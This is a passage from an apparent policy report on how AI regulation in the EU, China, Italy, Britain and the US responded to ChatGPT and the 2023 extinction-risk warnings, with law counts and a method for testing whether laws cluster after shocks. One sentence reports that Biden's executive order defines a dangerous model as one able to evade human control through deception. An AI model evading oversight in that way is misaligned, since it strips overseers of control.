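With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce an overall gap of more than about 6 points, so the 18-point rise probably reflects a real change. It is less clear that ChatGPT caused the rise. The two surveys sampled different people, and GPT-4 and several image generators also came out in the year between them. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

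The officials' support for specific policies, such as a tax on robots or audits of hiring software, did not change significantly. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, which makes a small change hard to detect. Still, officials seem to have become keener on regulation in general without settling on what it should do. Across the two surveys, 54% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

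*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined who was leading the public debate on AI in Sweden. A search of newspaper opinion pages from January 2000 to October 2023 found 74 articles mainly about AI. Academics wrote 31, people in business 15 and politicians 14. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, especially those about near-term risks such as bias and job losses.

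The timing of the rise fits a ChatGPT effect, but the count of authors covers the whole period, so it does not show that the launch put academics in the lead. The data also come from opinion pages, not parliament. Swedish politicians may have written little about AI in the press because the main decisions were being made in Brussels.

### The EU AI Act before and after the launch

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) traces the proposal to a 2020 Commission White Paper. Most of the proposed rules depended on an AI system's intended use. For example, software that ranked job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. This approach did not suit general-purpose AI, which has no single intended use.

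The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, tried three solutions under successive presidencies:

- **Slovenia, November 2021.** General-purpose AI would mostly fall outside the law, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). A company that gave such a system a specific purpose and put it on the market would take on the provider's duties, as the Council of the EU's progress report on the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) explains.
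- **France, May 2022.** General-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes would come under the law and have to meet some of its requirements, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).
- **Czechia, December 2022.** Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to these systems, but the EU would first have to consult, assess the impact and adopt a separate measure specifying how, according to the press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

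The Council adopted the Czech text on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, but the governments' ambassadors had already approved it on 18 November, before the launch. Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU proposes amendments to draft AI Act* (2022) describes the vote as the end of months of negotiation.

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, more than six months after ChatGPT's release. It added an article on "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and gave their makers duties that applied however customers used the models. The April 2022 draft report by Parliament's lead negotiators had no such article. Only some of Parliament's additions survived negotiations with the Council.

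| Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| All makers of foundation models must identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Only makers of models with "systemic risk" must do so |
| Makers must keep technical documentation | Kept, but many open-source models are exempt |
| Makers of generative models must summarise the copyrighted material they trained on | Widened to a summary of all training content, for all general-purpose models |
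| Makers must register their models in an EU database | Dropped; makers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
| Generative models must have safeguards against producing illegal content | Dropped as a separate duty |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Makers of these models must also test them, protect them against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents.

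The rules on general-purpose AI models nearly failed. On 17 October 2023, negotiators had possible compromises on them but no agreed wording, according to the Council of the EU's briefing on the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising AI companies, wanted lighter rules. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) shows that negotiators were still revising the exemption for open-source models in the first week of December, and they reached a deal on 8 December. The presidency of the Council had told governments in a note that the rules would also require a new body, the AI Office, to supervise the models centrally.

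Parliament's article appeared only in a version written after ChatGPT's launch, which is good evidence that the launch changed the content of the Act. But the Council had already moved from excluding general-purpose AI to partly including it, so Parliament might have tightened the rules somewhat anyway. Nothing in the timetable suggests that the launch sped up the law. Negotiators reached a deal almost 32 months after the proposal, and the dispute over models was one of the last obstacles. The chatbot boom had increased demand for rules on models, but it had also given European companies and their governments more reason to resist those rules.

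The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission the power to fine the models' makers from August 2026.

### China's two sets of rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules on "deep synthesis" in January 2022. The term covers software that uses techniques such as deep learning to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Deepfakes were a major concern, partly because a face-swapping app called Zao had alarmed many Chinese users in 2019. The CAC and two ministries issued the final rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch. The rules took effect in January 2023.

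China's rules already covered chatbots. Companies had to verify users' identities, check what users typed in and what the software produced, and label generated content that might mislead the public, including text from dialogue software that imitated a person. Companies that offered face or voice editing had to remind users to get consent from the person whose face or voice was being edited. A Chinese company that launched a product like ChatGPT in early 2023 would have faced these duties even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

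On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a second draft, this time specifically on generative AI. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Baidu had unveiled its Ernie Bot chatbot in March, and Alibaba presented a rival on the day the draft came out. ChatGPT therefore probably prompted the draft partly by inspiring these domestic products.

The CAC and six other agencies issued the final measures in July, three months after the draft, compared with ten months for the deep synthesis rules. The measures added duties to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property and personal information. They also required generated content to uphold "core socialist values".

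The agencies weakened several parts of the draft:

- The draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The final measures required companies to take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable.
- The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final measures dropped the deadline.
- The draft set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final measures referred to penalties in existing laws instead.
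- The final measures exempted organisations that developed or used generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

Even an accurate chatbot could not have met the first requirement all the time, so part of the weakening made the rules workable. The weakening also reflected the government's wish to let Chinese companies catch up with American ones. Enforcement began quickly, because companies had to register many public services with the CAC before launching them. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services.

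ChatGPT's launch seems to have led China to write new rules unusually fast. But the Cyberspace Administration of China was building on its earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, which had already given it a registration system and terms it could reuse.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that had applied since 2018, rather than writing new rules. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an emergency procedure, which removed the need to assemble a majority first.

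The Garante gave four main reasons:

1. OpenAI had not told people how it collected and used their data.
2. It had no apparent legal basis for using so much personal data to train its models.
3. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
4. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

The order also mentioned a leak on 20 March, when a fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The leak helps explain the timing, and ChatGPT's popularity helps explain why the Garante chose this product. But the Garante had already taken similar action in February against Replika, a much less famous companion chatbot, so its interest in the subject probably did not depend on ChatGPT.

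OpenAI blocked access from Italy. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April after making most of them. OpenAI published more information about training, let people in Europe object to the use of their data, offered to delete false information that it could not correct, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. Some of these changes applied to all of Europe. European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April.

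The Garante had won practical changes in four weeks by closing off the Italian market, but its formal penalty came twenty months later. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million and told OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed and said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy in the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025.

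The order was another example of conversion, since the Garante used an existing privacy law, the GDPR, to act on ChatGPT. That law gave it authority over personal data, but not over other worries such as cheating in schools or lost jobs.

### US state legislatures in 2023

Several American states had regulated particular uses of AI before ChatGPT. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, and examines regulatory laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. These laws often had bipartisan support, partly because AI was not yet part of either party's established agenda. Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators about AI in the winter before ChatGPT's launch, but only about 2% of those invited took part.

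Most state legislatures begin their sessions in January, so the first session after ChatGPT's launch started within weeks. According to LexisNexis, lawmakers in at least 28 states introduced AI bills or resolutions in early 2023. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 17 states with general AI measures in all of 2022. The two organisations may have counted differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real increase.

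Most of the new bills would have set up a task force, a commission or a government agency. Only one appeared to mention ChatGPT by name. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, had used the chatbot to help draft a bill that would make companies disclose how such models worked, assess their risks regularly and watermark generated text. By then, only Georgia had enacted any bills, including a budget measure that funded an AI manufacturing project.

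Congress did less. Representative Ted Lieu of California had ChatGPT write an entire resolution urging Congress to focus on AI, but the resolution never left committee. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has a computer science degree, told the *New York Times* that most of his colleagues did not know what AI was.

By the end of 2023, states had enacted 14 of the 191 AI bills introduced, according to Hatz and colleagues. Some of these laws set up working groups or required officials to list the AI systems their agencies used. Others restricted profiling, police use of AI or deepfakes in political advertisements, all of which were concerns before ChatGPT. Pluribus News' *How states responded to AI in 2023* (2023) concludes that states mostly began by trying to understand the technology.

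A task force can delay a decision or prepare for one. In the autumn of 2023, dozens of legislators from different states studied AI together in a working group. One of them, Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, sponsored a broad law on AI discrimination that his state adopted in May 2024. The law mainly concerned automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, so the shock of ChatGPT probably gave legislators the time and interest to deal with an older problem.

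### Where the launch mattered most

| Measure | First draft | Adoption | Enforcement | Probable effect of the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | 2024 | In stages from 2025 | Redirected it |
| China's deep synthesis rules | January 2022 | November 2022 | From January 2023 | None on the text |
| Italy's order | No earlier draft known | March 2023 | Immediate | Created it, together with a data leak |
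| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | From August 2023 | Created them |
| Most AI bills in US states | Early 2023 | Few adopted | Little to enforce | Raised attention |

The launch led to new measures only where an agency already had the legal power to act. The Garante could use the GDPR, and the CAC could issue binding rules without a legislative vote. The European Parliament was already considering a bill and could add to it. American legislators mostly lacked a bill that fitted ChatGPT, and many set up bodies to study what one should include. This roughly fits Kingdon's theory, since attention had the largest effect where a proposal or a legal power was ready.

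The AI Act and the deep synthesis rules are also evidence against premise 1, that institutions act mainly after shocks. Officials drafted both before ChatGPT existed, and neither followed a shock as large as its launch, though the alarm over Zao was a small shock. Without the launch, Europe would probably still have passed an AI Act, but with weaker rules for the companies that build the largest models. If smooth releases remove shocks, laws like this one will most likely still pass, but without a few important clauses.

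National governments' responses in late 2023, such as Britain's AI summit and President Biden's executive order, are harder to assess. By then hundreds of researchers and executives had publicly compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and governments were responding to these warnings as well as to ChatGPT.

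## The 2023 open letter and extinction-risk statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publicly asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems. In May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Both warnings were planned shocks, like the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Neither followed an accident or contained much that was new to specialists.

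### The request for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

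The signatories also wanted governments to set up new AI regulators, track very large computing facilities, fund safety research, and make developers liable for harm.

The open letter's signatories borrowed part of their argument from OpenAI. The company had written in February that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. The signatories quoted this passage and replied, "That point is now." They also wanted to "give society a chance to adapt", which is OpenAI's reason for releasing AI in small steps. But they disagreed with the company about whether society could adapt while developers kept training stronger models.

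By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed the open letter, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The total later passed 31,000. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, no leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in March.

### Why the extinction statement proposed no policy

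The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Experts who worry in private may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of names reduces that fear.

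The center left policy proposals out of the statement so that more people would sign it. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. Because the statement proposed no remedy, both people who wanted to ban advanced AI and executives who were building it could sign.

More than 300 people had signed the extinction-risk statement by the day of its release, according to Fortune (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Bengio had also signed the pause letter. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement.

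The three chief executives could have paused their own companies' work, as Paul Berg and his fellow biologists had done in 1974. But Berg's committee had named the experiments that scientists should defer, while the executives promised nothing. They also had competitors and, increasingly, products to sell. So although they had the most power to carry out a pause, they signed only the extinction statement, which did not ask for one.

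### A crowded spring

So much happened between March and June that the dates alone cannot show what moved governments.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March | The press covers the pause letter; Britain publishes a white paper on AI regulation |
| 13 April | Senator Chuck Schumer announces work on a framework for AI law |
| 24 April | Britain announces a £100 million AI taskforce |
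| 1 May | Hinton explains that he has left Google so he can speak freely about AI's dangers |
| 4 May | The White House meets the heads of four AI companies |
| 16 May | Altman asks a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces an AI safety summit |

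Public worry had also grown before the statement. The center's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

The clearest evidence of influence comes from Britain. The March white paper had mentioned existential risk only briefly, as high-impact but low-probability. By 24 May officials were taking it more seriously. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks Sunak discussed with the three executives, six days before the center published its statement.

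TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different account of the meeting. Two people with knowledge of it told the magazine that Sunak asked the executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The meeting took place before the statement was published, so Sunak would have had to know about it in advance. He may have, since the center had to collect signatures before publication, or the two people may have confused separate conversations. TIME also reports that Sunak used the meeting to invite the executives to the planned summit. If so, the summit was already in preparation when the statement appeared.

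The link is easier to document after 30 May. Sunak soon said that the government was looking "very carefully" at the risk. In June Ian Hogarth, the new chair of the British taskforce, cited the statement when he urged specialists to join. In October, Sunak (2023) read out the whole statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and argued that when the biggest developers warned of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

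In the same speech Sunak said that people did not need to lose sleep over extinction and that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The institute also grew out of the taskforce, which the government had funded before the statement. Officials originally meant the taskforce mainly to build up Britain's own AI capability, and it turned towards safety after Hogarth arrived in June. The statement may have helped to change the taskforce's purpose, but it could not have led the government to create the taskforce.

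The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Ten countries and leading companies also backed a policy paper on safety testing, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, described the companies' promises to give governments early access as "light" on detail. Quartz reports that Sunak, explaining why leaders had to act, again compared the possible risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

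Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction-risk statement in September 2023 when she proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, according to ANSA (2023). By then EU lawmakers had been working on the AI Act for more than two years.

### The White House and the Senate

Direct evidence from Washington is much weaker. On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have experts test models before release, protect unreleased models from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September.

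The White House had begun pressing the companies on safety by early May. Meta made the voluntary commitments even though its leaders had not signed the extinction statement, so a company could make them without endorsing the warning. Firms that hoped to avoid stricter rules also had a reason to volunteer.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. It required developers to tell the government about models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also told agencies that fund life-science projects to help prevent people from using AI to engineer dangerous biological materials, according to ITPro Today. Other parts dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs. The order's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human control through deception, though the order does not mention extinction.

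Much of the order continued earlier work. The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the government's standards agency had released a framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about. The anecdote is not strong evidence of the film's influence, but it shows how many influences a single decision can have.

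Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. One dealt partly with "doomsday scenarios", a subject that would have seemed odd on a Senate agenda a year earlier. But he had announced his plans for AI legislation in April, well before the statement. Hickok and Rotenberg write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that they urged him in June 2023 to hold public hearings instead. They argue that secrecy kept the press and public from understanding either the proposals or the need to act. If they are right, the closed format wasted some of the attention the spring's events had created.

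### How much the statement added

The extinction statement would probably have received little notice without ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers had published similar warnings for years. The two products made the warning easier to believe, and Altman's testimony had already shown senators that a leading developer wanted regulation. No comparable country experienced the products without the warnings, so researchers cannot measure the statement's effect separately from that of the products.

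Opinion polls have the same limitation. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. GPT-4, both warnings and many months of ordinary use all came between those two polls, so the polls can't separate their effects. Hickok and Rotenberg report that the share was also 52% in June 2026. The rise apparently lasted, which Anthony Downs's cycle of fading attention would not predict.

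Sunak and von der Leyen both quoted the extinction-risk statement in speeches, so it gave them language to justify what they were doing. It probably also gave them political cover, because a politician who talks about human extinction sounds less eccentric when quoting the people who build the technology. The evidence that the statement caused a new institution is much weaker, because the British taskforce, Schumer's project and the White House talks with companies had all begun earlier.

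### Does talk of extinction displace concern about present harms?

Some critics thought the warnings did harm by drawing attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. In POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Senator Cory Booker said he was concerned about existential dangers but stressed the immediate ones.

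Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers assigned each participant to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

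People who read headlines about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
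| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

If extinction warnings distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not recur in the larger third experiment. The only effect in the table that remained significant after correction was the 0.18-point rise in concern. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

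The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. They don't show what happens after years of such coverage, or inside a government, where ministers have limited time and money. Sunak said in 2023 that the British institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. When a later government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, officials said it would not focus on bias. This looks like one concern displacing another within an institution, but the change may have had more to do with a new emphasis on national security than with the Center for AI Safety's extinction-risk statement.

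### What remained in late 2026

| Measure from 2023 | Legal force | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US company commitments | Voluntary | Never became binding law |
| Schumer's forums | None | A report in 2024, but no comprehensive law |
| US executive order | Binding on agencies, with some duties for companies | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley declaration | None | The summits continue under other names |
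| UK AI Safety Institute | No power to compel companies | Renamed, still testing models |
| US AI Safety Institute | No power to compel companies | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The British institute has lasted best, partly because it received staff and money early. TIME put its public funding at £100 million, about ten times the American institute's budget. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch.

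The institute's experience also shows how little power the government had over the companies. British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and officials dropped the request after realising they could run their tests through a chat interface. The institute often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, so outsiders could not tell how much safer its work had made the models.

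At the Bletchley summit, the US announced its own AI safety institute (Fortune, 2023). The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 but did not close it, so the voluntary testing body lasted longer than the executive order, which had imposed duties.

The word "safety" also disappeared from the summits' names. *AI Safety Summit 2023* lists the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026 and an AI Summit planned for Geneva in 2027. An international scientific report on AI safety, a less visible product of Bletchley, kept closer to the original purpose. Bengio leads the report, which grew out of Sunak's proposal for an expert panel and had its second full edition in 2026.

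Congress has produced the fewest results. Schumer's bipartisan group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV in November 2026. Hickok and Rotenberg list bills on deceptive election material, political advertising, high-risk AI and personal data that never became law. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat preparing for his party to take control of the Senate in January 2027, conceded that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything".

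### Two readings of the result

The extinction statement may have made it respectable for governments to discuss a subject that most politicians had avoided. Sunak quoted it in a major speech, and Schumer included doomsday scenarios in his forums, although Sunak's meeting of 24 May shows that the subject was already becoming respectable before the statement. In November 2026 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped that the parties could agree on "addressing catastrophic risk". His remark is much weaker evidence of the statement's influence, because a lot had happened by then, including the Hugging Face breach.

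On the unfavourable reading, rare agreement among rival companies and leading scientists produced mostly promises, meetings and an executive order that the next president cancelled on his first day. In John Kingdon's terms, the statement described a problem without supplying a proposal. That made it easier to sign, but it also let each government respond with whatever policy it already preferred. Sunak could quote the statement and decline to regulate in the same speech without contradicting it.

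A more specific statement might not have achieved more. The pause letter made many proposals, but the companies kept training their models. Some of its less drastic ideas, such as tracking large training runs and funding safety research, appeared in the American executive order and the work of the British institute, but specialists had discussed both before 2023. Neither warning could give regulators new legal powers or force companies to accept a delay. The executive order came closest to a binding response, but Trump could cancel it without a vote in Congress because it had not needed one to take effect.

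## AI laws and standards between headline events

Between 2016 and 2025, American states enacted more than 400 laws that mention artificial intelligence, and few of them followed an event that most people would remember. These laws are a good test of premise 1, that institutions act mainly after shocks. If the premise is right, they should cluster after headline events like ChatGPT's launch.

### Yearly counts since 2016

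The longest series of counts appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and the *AI Index Report 2026*, two editions of a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). For bills introduced in the states, the table uses *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and *2025 State of State AI Policy*, both from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients.

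| Year | State bills introduced | State laws | US federal rules | National laws in 116 countries and territories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | – | Fewer than 10 | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | – | More than 40 |
| 2023 | Fewer than 200 | 49 | 25 | 30 |
| 2024 | 634 | 131 | 59 | 40 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 150 | 58 | – |

The number of new national AI laws peaked in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of that year. The number fell in 2023, when the launch should have begun to have an effect. The 2025 figure is not comparable because Stanford HAI changed its method and now covers only the G20 group of large economies, which passed no AI laws in 2016 and 11 in 2025. The change also lowered the total for the United States, from 27 laws by the end of 2024 in the 2025 edition to 25 by the end of 2025 in the 2026 edition.

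These counts are a poor guide to what the laws do. Stanford HAI counts any state law whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", such as a 2024 Massachusetts law that provided $1.26 billion for information technology, $25 million of it for AI. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the G20 figures, warns that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. The number of federal rules hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although many of the 2025 rules aimed to reduce regulation. Nearly half of the 58 rules in 2025 came from the Executive Office of the President, including President Trump's order replacing the Biden administration's AI policy.

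Trackers also disagree about what counts as an AI law. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports roughly 100 state laws for 2025, while MultiState reports 144 and Stanford HAI 150. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports 159. These counts differ by more than the change from 2024 to 2025, so comparisons are not very informative unless the figures come from the same tracker.

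### State laws before ChatGPT

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues studied the National Conference of State Legislatures' list of state AI bills from 2018 to 26 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Of the 181 bills, 27 had become law. Illinois had restricted the use of race in software that predicts whether someone is fit for a job or a loan, Colorado had barred insurers from using discriminatory algorithms, and Delaware had told its agencies to plan for jobs lost to AI.

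The researchers then estimated what made a state more likely to adopt an AI law in a given year. Adoption was less likely when unemployment or inflation was high, and somewhat more likely when Democrats controlled the whole state government. It also became more likely each year. In the version of their model that lets a state adopt more than one law, the odds of adoption rose about fivefold a year, with the other factors held constant. That figure is probably too precise, because inflation is the same for every state in a given year, and with so few years in the data it is hard to separate the effects of inflation and time.

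A neighbouring state's AI law made no clear difference to a state's own lawmaking. Parinandi told Grossmann (2025) in *Making AI policy* that states were not yet paying much attention to one another's laws, and that legislators were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem". He thought consumer groups had promoted the laws that protect the public, while large technology companies had promoted those meant to attract investment. Both groups can campaign for years without a shock to prompt them.

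About 15% of the bills in the study had become law. According to MultiState, the share was 16% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Legislators therefore introduced many more bills after ChatGPT, but each bill was no more likely to pass. Most bills are better evidence of attention than of action, and even the laws can be modest. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) counted 136 laws out of 1,136 bills in 2025 and found that only 26 of the laws regulated AI companies directly.

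State AI bills have increased in 2026, but fewer have become law. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents startups, counts more than 1,500 bills in that year's sessions. Brennen counts 109 laws enacted by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell from 39 to 29, perhaps because the Trump administration was threatening to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold broadband funding.

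### How to test for clustering

A list of laws passed after a shock proves little when the number of laws is rising anyway. A fairer test has five steps:

1. Choose the shock and the length of the window after it before looking at the counts.
2. Work out the trend from the counts before the shock, and use it to predict how many measures institutions would have adopted in the window anyway.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual number. The result is the excess.
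4. Do the same for placebo dates.
5. Check how the excess after the shock ranks among all the dates.

Suppose a country's AI laws double every year, and that it passes 10, 20, 40 and 80 of them in four successive years.

| Date tested | Laws in the year before | Laws in the year after | Simple increase | Trend predicts | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
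| End of year 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| End of year 3 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0 |

If a famous chatbot had come out at the end of year 2, a simple before-and-after comparison would show that lawmaking doubled after its release. But the comparison would also show a doubling at the end of years 1 and 3, when nothing happened. The excess is zero at every date, so there is no sign that the chatbot had any effect. If the country had instead passed 60 laws in year 3, the excess would be 20, and those extra laws would need an explanation.

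The ranking in step 5 needs many dates. Among 20 dates, a shock that had no effect would still have the largest excess about one time in 20. Stanford HAI's state series has only nine year-to-year changes, so ChatGPT would rank first about one time in nine even if it had no effect.

### The test on American data

Attention in Congress jumped after ChatGPT's launch. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017 and 18 in 2022. Growth at that rate would have produced about 23 in 2023, but there were 131, and there were still 102 in 2025. The earlier trend is very unlikely to explain a jump that large, but ChatGPT may not be the only cause, because GPT-4 and the two public warnings also came in 2023.

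The result for state laws is much less clear. Stanford HAI reports one law in 2016 and fewer than 10 in 2020. If the 2020 figure was 9, the number grew by about 73% a year, and continuing at that rate gives these predictions:

| Year | Trend predicts | Actual | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 | 49 | 2 |
| 2024 | 81 | 131 | 50 |
| 2025 | 140 | 150 | 10 |

On these figures, state legislatures passed about as many AI laws in the first year after ChatGPT as they would have without it, and more than the trend predicted the year after. But the predictions depend heavily on the 2020 figure. If it was 5 instead of 9, the trend predicts only 17 laws for 2023 and 25 for 2024, and the actual numbers look like a large response to the shock.

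Stanford HAI's totals for each state add up to 265 AI laws from 2016 to 2024. Subtracting the 131 passed in 2024 and the 49 passed in 2023 leaves 85 for the seven years to 2022. If no year before 2021 had more than 9, at least 48 of those 85 passed in 2021 and 2022, an average of at least 24 a year. State lawmaking had therefore more than doubled from its 2020 level before ChatGPT could have affected it, so the launch may have helped the growth continue but did not start it.

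The excess in 2024 could be a delayed response to the shock, since legislators who became interested in AI in early 2023 might have needed a year to study it and draft a bill. It could also reflect the presidential election that year, when many states passed laws against faked campaign material. Yearly totals cannot separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would need the date and subject of every law, and ideally the date of its first draft.

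### Legislative calendars

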